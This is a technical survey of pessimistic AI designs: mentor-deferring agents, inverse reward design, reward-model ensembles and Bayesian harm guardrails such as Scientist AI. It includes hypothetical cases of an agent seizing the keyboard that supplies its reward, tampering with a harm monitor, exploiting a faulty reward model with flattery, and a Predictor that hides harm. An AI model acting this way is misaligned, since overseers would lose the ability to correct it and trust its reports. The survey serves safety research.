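Most earlier methods for planning against the worst case assumed that the environment had finitely many states and that the agent already knew roughly where each action would lead from each one. Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent could learn this only by visiting every failure the method was meant to avoid. Their agent may never see the same situation twice, and its environment can depend on the whole history. They assume only that the true environment is among the agent's candidate models.

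### Planning for the worst credible world

A *world-model* gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action. The agent starts with a prior weight for every world-model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It learns from every step, whoever chose the action, because the environment's response is evidence either way. It also keeps a set of mentor-models, and it updates their weights only when the mentor acts. At each step the agent does the following:

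1. It ranks the world-models by weight and collects them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β.
2. For each policy, it calculates the expected reward under every collected model and keeps the lowest figure, the policy's *pessimistic value*.
3. It selects the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were correct.
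5. It defers to the mentor if that figure exceeds the pessimistic value of the selected policy by more than a random positive amount. It also defers if every policy has a pessimistic value of zero. Otherwise, it takes the selected policy's next action.

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how pessimistic the agent is and is unrelated to the penalty on KL divergence. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of future rewards, with less weight on later ones.

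Suppose the agent runs a machine and can either keep it at its usual speed or try a speed nobody has used before. The table shows the value of each option under three world-models.

| World-model | Weight | Usual speed | Untried speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faster is better | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B: the untried speed wrecks the machine | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C: the machine is about to fail at any speed | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

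An ordinary reward maximiser would choose the untried speed because its expected value is 0.81, against 0.59 for the usual speed. At β = 0.8 the pessimistic agent would do the same, because model A alone exceeds that fraction. At β = 0.95 the agent also collects model B, which gives the untried speed a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent keeps to the usual speed. At β = 0.995 it collects all three models, and both options have a pessimistic value of zero, so it defers to the mentor. If the mentor then runs the machine at the usual speed and a positive reward arrives, that reward rules out model C, and the agent can use that speed by itself.

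The random amount in the last step makes deferral more likely when the mentor might do much better. Suppose β = 0.95 and the agent draws model A and a mentor-model in which the mentor knows a technique worth 0.8. The mentor's advantage is then 0.2. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent has a 10% chance of deferring.

### Leaving new events to the mentor

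Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns any event *E* that has not happened yet. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes the action that makes *E* happen for the first time. Either the mentor takes that action or *E* never happens. The probability is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

where *w* is the prior weight of the true environment and *c* is a positive constant that depends on *E*. The guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime.

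The proof uses a twin, as Theorem 1 did for the Bayesian imitator, but this twin makes the agent safer. The twin is a world-model that matches the true environment until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant *c* is the ratio of the twin's weight to the true model's. The two models make identical predictions until *E* happens, so the ratio doesn't change before then.

The models that the agent leaves out hold less than 1 − β of the total weight. If the twin has more than that, the agent must have included it, so any plan whose next action causes *E* has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent prefers a plan with a positive pessimistic value if there is one, and otherwise defers.

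This reasoning can fail only if misleading observations push the true model's weight too low, which also lowers the twin's weight. As with the imitator, the inverse of the true model's weight is a martingale, so the chance that this weight ever falls to (1 − β)/*c* is at most (1 − β)/(*cw*).

The designers don't have to describe the events they fear, only choose limits on computing time and memory. The agent considers every world-model that runs within those limits. The theorem then covers any event that a program can check within slightly tighter limits, because the twin has to make the check at every step. If world-models can use time proportional to *t*² over *t* steps, for example, each check can take time proportional to *t*. In a post introducing the agent, Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead". The designers would need only an upper limit on how hard that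 condition is to compute.

The word "about" in that example matters because, in the theorem, an event happens at the moment of an action. If the agent lights a slow fuse, it is too late to avoid the explosion by the time it appears in the agent's observations. To protect anyone, the event has to be "taking an action that will probably lead to an explosion". Cohen notes that the theorem covers events of this kind too, but that they may be harder to compute. A twin could predict the explosion by running its own copy of the true world-model forward, which might add little to the twin's length but a great deal to its running time.

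### How much pessimism a guarantee requires

Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 0.1, and checking for the event adds 20 bits to the program. If each extra bit halves a model's weight, *c* is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. For a 99% guarantee, 1 − β can be at most

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 2^{-20} \approx 9.5\times 10^{-10}$$

The agent must therefore plan for the worst case among models that together cover all but about a billionth of its belief. If the check takes 40 bits, the fraction left out falls to about 10⁻¹⁵, and at 1,000 bits (only 125 bytes of code) it falls to about 10⁻³⁰⁴. A program that recognises a disaster for humanity from an agent's observations could be much longer than that.

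Cohen and Hutter suggest that an initial period of mentor-led actions could raise *w*, as it could for the imitator. But even raising *w* from 0.1 to 1 would increase the permitted value of 1 − β only tenfold. The mentor-led period would leave *c* unchanged, because the twin and the true model agree about everything the agent has seen.

As long as the true model keeps enough weight, the agent keeps every twin whose *c* is at least 2⁻²⁰. The same 99% guarantee therefore holds jointly for all events at least that simple, so the designers don't have to divide the 1% risk among them.

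A much lower β may be enough to prevent some kinds of misbehaviour. Suppose people in an office type in the agent's reward after judging its work. The agent might think its past rewards depended on how satisfied the people were, or only on which keys somebody pressed. If the second explanation is right, the agent could earn maximal reward forever by seizing the keyboard and fending off anyone who tried to take it back. An ordinary Bayesian agent would have a reason to try this to find out which explanation is correct. A pessimistic agent that takes both explanations seriously would give the plan a low pessimistic value, because seizing the keyboard would leave people dissatisfied and so earn little reward if the first explanation is right.

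If the keyboard explanation has 60% of the weight and the satisfaction explanation 30%, any β of at least 0.6 includes both. Cohen finds this argument more intuitive than the theorem and expects it to work at much lower values of β. But it depends on the agent giving the satisfaction explanation a reasonable share of its belief, and Cohen and Hutter present it as informal motivation and have not settled it.

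### Whether the agent would always defer

Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the Alignment Newsletter, objected that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer to its mentor, which would make it useless. He was building on doubts Cohen raised in the same post. Cohen wrote that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism, that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it began to act, and that it might never become much better than a human.

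Two theorems answer the literal version of the objection. Both assume that the mentor's true policy is among the mentor-models, and that the actual reward never falls below some small positive number. For any fixed β below 1, the following hold with probability 1:

- The value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches what the mentor would achieve from the same position, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero.
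- The probability of deferring tends to zero.

The two results are connected. If the mentor would keep outperforming the agent, the agent would keep deferring often enough to observe the consequences of the mentor's behaviour. Its credible world-models would come to agree about those consequences. The agent's pessimistic estimate of the value of acting like the mentor would then approach the true value, and the agent would do at least as well as the mentor when acting on its own.

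The minimum reward deals with cases where every plan looks worthless to the agent. Some new events happen whatever the agent does, such as the arrival of step 1,024. If the agent takes the twin for that event seriously, all its options have a pessimistic value of zero when the step arrives, so it defers. A positive reward then rules out the twin. Cohen and Hutter proved that such occasions eventually stop. If the designers mistakenly let the reward reach zero, the agent could lose its performance guarantees but not its safety guarantee.

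The practical version of the objection still holds, because neither theorem indicates how long the agent takes. The pessimistic imitator at least has a finite, though enormous, bound on the number of questions it asks. Cohen and Hutter write that nobody has found finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments, apart from bounds on prediction errors, and that traps rule out the usual limits on lost reward. The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation, even if an early mistake has ruined its prospects.

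The only stronger performance guarantee that anyone has proved in this setting is *asymptotic optimality*, which requires an agent's value to approach the best possible. Cohen and Hutter showed in separate work that an agent with this property can't be safe, which is a reason to accept the weaker guarantee.

In later forum comments (*All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*), Cohen conceded that the agent is intractable and might need an enormously long training period, but called these "computer science problems, not philosophy problems". That is a fair defence of the concept, but it gives little help to a designer who has to choose a method now. For a practical version, Cohen proposes replacing the search over all credible models with an adversary that would look for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look foolish. In a 2023 thesis, Cohen says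 that both this agent and the pessimistic imitator need more efficient ways of measuring uncertainty, and develops a faster statistical model for that purpose.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that the agent could outperform people. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have observed. An agent with β = 0.99 could be expected to exploit such patterns. However, the calculation above required β to be about 0.999999999. With that value, the agent could rely only on patterns it was almost certain were real, and people may miss far fewer of those.

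### How the agent outperforms a coin-flipping mentor

Cohen and Hutter give a simple example in which the agent does better than its mentor. At each step, the agent or the mentor chooses heads or tails. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so its average reward is 0.75. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

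This follows from the performance result. From every late step onwards, the agent's discounted average has to be at least 0.75, give or take an amount that shrinks to zero. Suppose it alternated, starting with tails. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, its average from that point would be

$$0.5 + 0.5\times\frac{0.9}{1+0.9} \approx 0.737$$

This is too low because the better reward always comes second. To make up the difference, the agent must choose heads more often than tails.

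Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approached 1, and this example shows that it doesn't. Suppose an observer is trying to decide whether the choices come from a fair coin or one slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99% sure of the bias. With the pessimistic agent, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually, if the suspected bias is small enough.

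This is compatible with the safety theorem, which forbids only the agent's taking the final step to a simple event that has not happened before, such as "the observer becomes 99% sure". Together, the results imply that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably bring the evidence close to 99% and leave the last flip to the mentor. An event that would be rare if the mentor always acted can therefore become certain without the agent ever causing it in the theorem's sense. Here the event is harmless, but if the agent could bring a machine close to failure through familiar actions, the mentor might unknowingly take the last step. To prevent that, the agent would need to take seriously a twin that detects that failure is near, and such a twin may be more complicated.

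### Comparing the two kinds of caution

The corollary "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" applies the safety theorem to the event of taking an action that the mentor would take with probability zero. The mentor never makes this event happen, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never makes it happen first, so it probably never happens.

The corollary holds only if some program can recognise such actions within the time and memory limits. Nobody has to write it, but its length determines *c*. For a human mentor, the program might have to include much of what makes that person refuse an action. The pessimistic imitator pursues the same goal more directly, by using models of the mentor.

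| | Caution about the mentor's actions | Caution about the environment |
|---|---|---|
| What the candidate models must include | The mentor's true policy | The true environment |
| What the agent is unlikely to do | Diverge from the mentor by more than the KL budget | Be the first to cause a sufficiently simple event |
| Harm it can miss | A rare mistake by the mentor that the agent makes common | Harm that has a precedent or takes a long program to recognise |

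Suppose an operator who sees a cracked machine for the first time would very occasionally restart it out of carelessness. As before, a KL budget can let an agent make this rare mistake every time. The 2020 agent, which is cautious about its environment, leaves the first restart to the operator, who will probably not do it. But if the operator does restart the machine once and nothing breaks, the 2020 agent can restart cracked machines every day, which would soon exhaust a lifetime KL budget. It has no limit on how often it repeats something that has a precedent. The twin for "restarting a cracked machine" has already made a wrong prediction, so only twins for narrower events, such as "restarting a machine with two cracks", remain to restrain the agent.

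Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator is also better suited to rare events, because there is a limit on how much more likely they can become than under the demonstrator. The coin-flip example shows that the 2020 agent has no such limit. But the 2020 agent has more freedom to improve on its mentor. It can keep improving indefinitely in familiar ways, whereas for an agent with a KL budget, every nat of divergence from the mentor counts against that budget.

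The two methods also depend on the mentor differently. Rubi Hudson objected in a forum discussion that the 2020 agent is safe only if its mentor knows what is safe. Cohen replied that the mentor only has to *act* safely. For example, a mentor might never mix two particular chemicals, even if they don't know that the mixture explodes.

Cohen cited another corollary of the safety theorem, which holds whatever the mentor would do. With the same probability as before, no plan has a positive pessimistic value at the moment it would cause an unprecedented event, so the agent has no reason to work towards such an event. This helps protect against an agent that seeks disaster as a means to reward, but it doesn't stop a reckless mentor from causing a disaster when the agent defers.

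### Good events that have never happened

The safety theorem applies to any new event that is simple enough, good or bad. If nobody has ever cured a certain disease, the twin for "administering the first cure" predicts zero reward forever, just as the twin for the first explosion does. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave both to its mentor.

*"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* (2020) illustrates the problem with an agent that unexpectedly finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons. Nobody should press the button if it starts a launch, but somebody should press it at once if it cancels a launch already under way. The right amount of caution depends on what the button does, but β is the same in both cases.

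The mentor can still press the button if the agent asks in time. If a credible model predicts zero reward from now on whatever the agent does, the agent is certain to defer. But if the missiles are an hour away, carrying on as normal still has a positive pessimistic value, because the agent would collect some reward before they land. It then defers only if it draws models in which the mentor would do much better. Suppose it draws a world-model in which pressing the button is worth 0.8 and a mentor-model in which the mentor presses it, while carrying on has a pessimistic value of 0.1. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent has a 35% chance of deferring at that step. The chance can't exceed 50% in such a case, because values lie between 0 and 1. An agent that decides every second would probably still ask in time, but one that decides every hour might not.

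## Applying caution to what the designer values

An agent can also be cautious about what its designers want. It can keep several hypotheses about their utility, rather than assuming the written reward captures it, and choose a plan that does acceptably under all the credible ones. This resembles the worst-case choice over world-models, but these hypotheses disagree about how good an outcome is, and the agent may never observe anything that shows which is right.

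### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from how people write rewards. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour in them. The reward is therefore good evidence about the designer's utility in those situations but poor evidence elsewhere.

Their example is an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer never thinks about lava. The robot scores a route by counting its features, such as cells of dirt and cells of grass, and multiplying each count by a weight. Write *w̃* for the weights in the written reward and φ̃ for the average feature counts that this reward produces in the training environment. The probability that the engineer's utility has weights *w* is then

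$$P(w\mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; P(w)\,\frac{e^{\,\gamma\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}$$

where *P*(*w*) is the prior and γ is how good the robot assumes the engineer to be at writing rewards. *Z*(*w*) accounts for how well the other rewards the engineer could have written would have done, judged by *w*. A utility becomes more credible if the written reward leads to behaviour that scores well under it, compared with those alternatives.

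The training environment contains no lava, so every route there has a lava count of zero. The lava weight therefore cancels out of the formula, and the robot's belief about it remains equal to the prior. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or 10 per cell. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected utility treats lava as neutral and drives across it to save a few steps. A robot that plans for the worst of the three values goes around the lava, so uncertainty about utility protects the robot only if its planner is averse to that uncertainty.

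Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps replaced 5% of the terrain with lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell in four versions of the task:

- The robot could detect lava, but nothing in training showed what weight it should have.
- Two sensors agreed during training. On lava, one reported grass and the other reported the target.
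- The robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements per cell. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- A classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used the labels.

In the first three versions, a robot that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning largely avoided the lava, while one that maximised the reward as written often drove into it. The classifier made the task much harder for both robots. Once the classifier has labelled a lava cell as a target, the planner can no longer detect that the cell is unusual.

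These maps are small and artificial. Computing *Z*(*w*) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations. One of them treats the written reward as a set of γ demonstrations of good behaviour in the training environment. The method assumes that some weighted sum of the features comes close to the designer's utility. They expect it to fail if, for example, the robot sees terrain only as colour values.

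### How a worst-case rule can go wrong

Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about its designer's utility and three options.

| Option | Utility 1 (weight 0.95) | Utility 2 (weight 0.05) | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 20 | −100 | 14 | −100 |
| Plan B | 6 | 5 | 5.95 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected utility would choose plan A, despite a 5% chance that the designer would regard it as a disaster. An agent that follows the worst-case rule would choose plan B, which gives up some of the likely gain but is good under both hypotheses about what the designer values.

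Adding a third utility, with a weight of 0.1%, that gives plan B a score of −1 barely changes the plan's expected utility, which falls to 5.94. But plan B's worst case is now −1, so an agent following the worst-case rule does nothing. With enough possible utilities, almost any useful plan will look slightly harmful under one of them, so the agent needs a cut-off. If it ignores utilities with a weight below 1%, it goes back to plan B, but if it ignores those below 10%, it also drops the second utility and chooses plan A.

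Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' planner had an implicit cut-off because it used only a random sample of utilities from the posterior. In a sample of 100, a utility with a weight of 0.05 is almost certain to appear, while one with a weight of 0.001 has about a 10% chance. This is convenient, but it means the agent's caution about unlikely disasters depends partly on which utilities happen to be sampled.

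The hypotheses also need a common scale. Adding 110 to every score under the second utility doesn't change how that utility ranks the plans, but plan A's scores become 20 and 10, plan B's become 6 and 115, and the worst-case rule switches to plan A. To prevent this, the designers can give one reference option a score of zero under every utility. If that option is doing nothing, the rule can never choose a plan that scores below doing nothing under any retained utility.

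The size of the units still affects which acceptable plan wins. A plan C that scores 4 and 8 loses to plan B, because its worst score is 4 and plan B's is 5. Halving all the scores under the second utility makes plan C win, because its worst score is still 4 while plan B's falls to 2.5.

In Lavaland, the choice of reference point made a substantial difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the starting position, the average features seen in training, and a measure of the reward available across all routes. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps still offered routes similar to the training ones. The researchers expect the best choice to vary by task. Doing nothing, for example, would be a poor reference for an agent already driving a car.

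The robot in Lavaland, like the agent that plans for the worst credible world, would avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

### Several reward models in place of one

Language-model developers usually learn a reward from human preferences, so they can represent uncertainty about utility by training several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste and colleagues, compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the average, the lowest score (*worst-case optimisation*), and the average minus λ times their variance (*uncertainty-weighted optimisation*).

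Suppose three models give an honest reply scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65, and give a reply full of flattery 2.0, 0.2 and 0.3. The flattering reply has the higher average, 0.83 against 0.65, because one faulty model pulls its average up. Its lowest score is 0.2, against 0.6 for the honest reply, so the worst-case rule chooses the honest reply. As long as at least one model doesn't overestimate a reply, the reply is at least as good as its lowest score.

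A variance penalty is less strict, but it can reject a plan for being unexpectedly good. In the earlier table, any λ above about 0.012 makes plan B beat plan A. A plan D that scores 6 under the first utility and 106 under the second is never worse than plan B, but with λ = 0.02 its penalised score is 1.5, compared with 5.95 for plan B. The worst-case rule would not rank plan D below plan B.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) puts such rules into one framework, in which a distribution of possible rewards replaces the single score. One version imagines an adversary who can shift probability towards the worse rewards but pays a price κ for each nat of KL divergence from the original distribution. If reward *rᵢ* has probability *pᵢ*, a standard calculation gives an effective reward of

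$$-\kappa\,\ln\sum_i p_i\,e^{-r_i/\kappa}$$

A very high κ gives the average, and a κ close to zero gives the worst case. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula gives the average minus the variance divided by 2κ, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule. For the two utilities in the table, plan A is worth 9.0 at κ = 100 and −0.3 at κ = 50, while plan B is worth 5.95 at both.

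This softer rule has less need for a sharp cut-off. At κ = 50, the third utility, with its weight of 0.001, lowers plan B's value only to 5.94. But if that utility scored plan B at −1,000, the value would fall to about −655. The value depends on how bad an outcome might be as well as how likely it is, so a single far-fetched hypothesis can still dominate the calculation unless its predicted losses are bounded.

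As with ensembles of imitators, all these rules work well only if the members make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews the early evidence. In 2022, Gleave and Irving found that disagreement among language reward models was only weakly related to their errors, partly because all the models were fine-tuned from the same language model. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles held up better under optimisation when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning.

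Averaging reward models reduces error less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models reduces this to 0.45 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.77 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models could never reduce it below 0.71.

Separate pretraining runs are expensive, and even ensembles of fine-tuned models use extra memory and computing time. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore aims for a measure of uncertainty that developers can add to any single trained reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty either with ensembles or by prompting a language model.

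*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises a response if the reward model's internal features take values that were rare among responses from the model after supervised fine-tuning. It measures departures in standard deviations, so a departure of 0.5 counts as five units if the feature's standard deviation among those responses was 0.1, but only half a unit if it was 1. This is close to the original idea of staying near a base policy, except that it measures distance in the features that determine the reward.

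Pessimism about rewards and pessimistic imitation can lead to nearly the same formula. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) studies a method that trains a language model directly on preferences. The trained policy π_ℓ has an *implicit reward* for each response, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under π_ℓ to its probability under the base policy. The paper trains several policies on different parts of the data. To give their implicit rewards a common zero, it subtracts each policy's average implicit reward over the recorded responses to the same prompt that the policy didn't train on. It then takes the lowest result for each response.

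Substituting this lowest reward into the exact solution for a KL penalty makes the base policy cancel out. The result is

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\,\frac{\pi_\ell(a\mid x)}{g_\ell(x)}$$

where *g*_ℓ(*x*) is the correction that sets the common zero. Apart from this correction, the formula takes the lowest probability that any policy gives to each response, as the pessimistic imitator does, and then rescales. The rescaling removes the option of declining to act, so the policy has to choose something even when its members disagree completely.

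### Bounding the probability of harm

Designers can avoid some of the difficulties with scales by asking only how likely an action is to cause harm. Every hypothesis then gives a probability between 0 and 1, so none can dominate by using larger units. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use this idea to build a *guardrail*, a check that rejects an agent's proposed action if the risk is too high.

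Their candidate models describe how the world works and also what counts as harm. The designers may describe harm in ordinary language, and any ambiguity becomes a disagreement between models. The guardrail forms a top set from the posterior weights by the same rule as the pessimistic imitator, with the same threshold α. It then takes the *highest* probability of harm that any model in the set predicts. If the true model has a prior weight *w* and α is less than δ*w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

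$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\ \text{true model}) \;\le\; \max_{\nu\,\in\,\text{top set}} P(\text{harm}\mid x,\nu)$$

for every proposed action *x* at every step. The martingale argument from the pessimistic imitator proves this, because it keeps the true model in the top set. The guardrail rejects the action if the right-hand side exceeds a limit *C*.

Suppose an agent proposes restarting a machine, and the designers have set *C* at 5%.

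| Model | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The fault was a loose cable | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| The motor is worn | 0.09 | 2% |
| The casing is cracked | 0.01 | 60% |

The average risk is 0.87%, so a guardrail that averages the models allows the restart. With α = 0.05, the top set contains the first two models and the highest risk among them is 2%, so a guardrail that uses the highest risk also allows it. With α = 0.005, the set also includes the third model, which raises the highest risk to 60%, and this guardrail rejects the restart.

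The theorem doesn't require independent observations, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent observations from a fixed source. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability of harm under that model, picks the model with the highest product, and uses that model's probability of harm as the bound. In the example, it picks the cracked-casing model. The bound is sure to hold eventually, but the result doesn't specify how many observations this takes.

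Both results require the list of candidates to include the true model. The designers also need a source of information about harm, which the agent might tamper with. Harm may mean what really happened in one model and whatever the monitoring system records in another. The two models make identical predictions while the monitoring works, so a small enough α keeps both in the top set. If tampering with the monitor counts as harm under the first model, the guardrail can then reject the agent's first attempt. This matters because a successful attempt would produce evidence against that model.

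Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a game with ten possible actions. A hidden string of ten bits determined each action's average reward, and the agent learned about the string from the rewards it received. Any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode, so seeking reward conflicted with staying safe. They ran each guardrail for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

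When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the models, and was sometimes worse on both reward and safety. When α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

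The results fit the theorem but don't show a practical advantage for taking the maximum. There were 1,024 possible strings with equal prior weights, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee once α reaches about 0.001. The values of α that left the agent free to act were probably well above 0.001.

The limit *C* applies to each action separately, so the risk accumulates over many actions. Even a guardrail given the true string allowed many explosions at *C* = 0.1, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per step. Bengio and colleagues list several other open problems, including how to find the most alarming credible model quickly and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

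### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop a guardrail of this kind as part of a design called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) sets out the current safety case. The design's central component is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a given statement is true.

Two requirements are meant to stop the Predictor from developing goals. The first is that most text enters the training set as a record that a particular person made a claim, which leaves open whether the claim is true. The Predictor can then learn to explain what people write without learning to write as they do. The second, *consequence-invariance*, is that training must never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates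 the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to make the prediction come true.

Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of some specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user gets an answer. If the chance were 1% with the answer withheld, releasing it would raise the log-odds by about 3.7.

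Withholding the answer is the zero point, as doing nothing was in the example with three plans. Bengio and colleagues note that this assumes withholding is the conservative option. An agent that takes actions would need another safe default.

This guardrail is less pessimistic than the 2024 version in that it uses the Predictor's own estimate, which approximates an average over hypotheses, with a conservative threshold, rather than searching for the most alarming credible hypothesis. In the machine example, the average risk was 0.87%, while it was 60% under the most alarming model. The new safety case also measures harm by the Bayesian posterior rather than by the true state of the world, so it doesn't cover dangers that the data don't reveal.

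Its main theorem addresses a different risk, that training might produce a Predictor that systematically hides harm:

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Randomly initialised Predictors can be grouped by their training loss, and *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any one group. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R*_shell were one in a trillion and *C*_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

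The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the safety case depends on the argument that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, which are unlikely to arise by chance, and that consequence-invariant training does not directly favour them. If harm required 40 particular underestimates and each had an independent 50% chance of occurring, the chance of all 40 would be about one in a trillion. But a single internal feature that lowered every estimate of harm could produce all 40. They argue that such patterns are also rare at any given level of loss, but they have not measured how rare.

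LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case based on assumptions and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to the programme. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that monitors other companies' AI systems and blocks actions it rates as too risky.

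## What the guarantees assume: a true model among the candidates and a small enough threshold

The guarantees for the pessimistic imitator, the 2020 planner and the 2024 guardrail all depend on the true model, whether of the demonstrator or of the environment, keeping enough weight to be taken into account. This requires the true model to be among the candidates and the threshold to be low enough relative to that model's starting weight.

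### When none of the candidates is right

Cohen and Hutter point out that the list could in theory include every world-model a program can express. This would make the assumption harmless, but no computer could then run the agent. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda mention a smaller list of programs whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the history. This makes the imitator computable, but it leaves out any demonstrator whose choices take longer to work out. The planner's environment may also contain computers as powerful as its own, which a candidate can't simulate exactly with only a fraction of the agent's computing time.

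Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that assuming a true model among the candidates is unrealistic in many settings, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They leave approximate models to later research. They think it plausible that if the best available approximation rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they haven't proved this.

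The guarantees can fail badly when all the candidate models leave out the same thing. Suppose a machine operator stops the machine on 10% of daytime steps but never at night, when a hospital depends on it. Half of all steps are at night. The three candidate models ignore the time of day and give stopping a fixed probability of 0%, 5% or 10%. The operator's first stop rules out the 0% model. After 1,000 observed choices, the 5% model will typically be ahead of the 10% model by about 18 million to one, and more data would only strengthen the 5% model's lead. With α = 0.001, it is then the only model in the top set, so the imitator never asks for help again. An agent can then stop the machine at night with certainty at a divergence of 3 nats from the imitator, although its divergence from the operator is infinite.

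Bengio and colleagues have a partial result for this situation. If the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, as it did on the 5% model. Their harm bound then applies to the harm that the nearest candidate predicts. That may be far from the true risk, because a candidate can predict ordinary observations very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. They also show that the posterior can fail to concentrate on even a true model when the observations aren't independent, as an agent's usually aren't.

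Extending the earlier proofs gives some idea of how good an approximation has to be. Suppose one candidate's probability for every action always stays within a factor of *e*^ε of the demonstrator's. An agent within *b* nats of the pessimistic imitator is then within *b* + ε*m* nats of the demonstrator over *m* actions, provided that this candidate stays in the top set. The chance that it drops out during *n* questions is at most

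$$\frac{\alpha}{w}\,e^{\varepsilon n}$$

where *w* is its prior weight. With errors of 0.1% per action, 10,000 actions add 10 nats to the divergence, and 10,000 questions make the bound on dropping out 22,000 times larger. Over a million actions the addition is 1,000 nats, which leaves almost no protection. The condition also fails completely if the candidate gives even a tiny probability to something the demonstrator would never do.

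### How small alpha has to be

For both the imitator and the guardrail, α must be below δ*w*, where δ is the risk the designers will accept of losing the true model. The planner's equivalent, 1 − β, must be even smaller.

When each extra bit of program length halves a model's weight, *w* falls quickly. The table assumes 10 possible actions and a 1% chance of losing the true model. The last column gives the theoretical limit on the sum of the cubed asking probabilities.

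| Length of the true model | Largest α | Limit on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| 100 bits | 8 × 10⁻³³ | 6 × 10¹²⁸ |
| 1,000 bits | 10⁻³⁰³ | 10¹²¹² |
| 1,000,000 bits | 10 to the power −301,032 | 10 to the power 1,204,128 |

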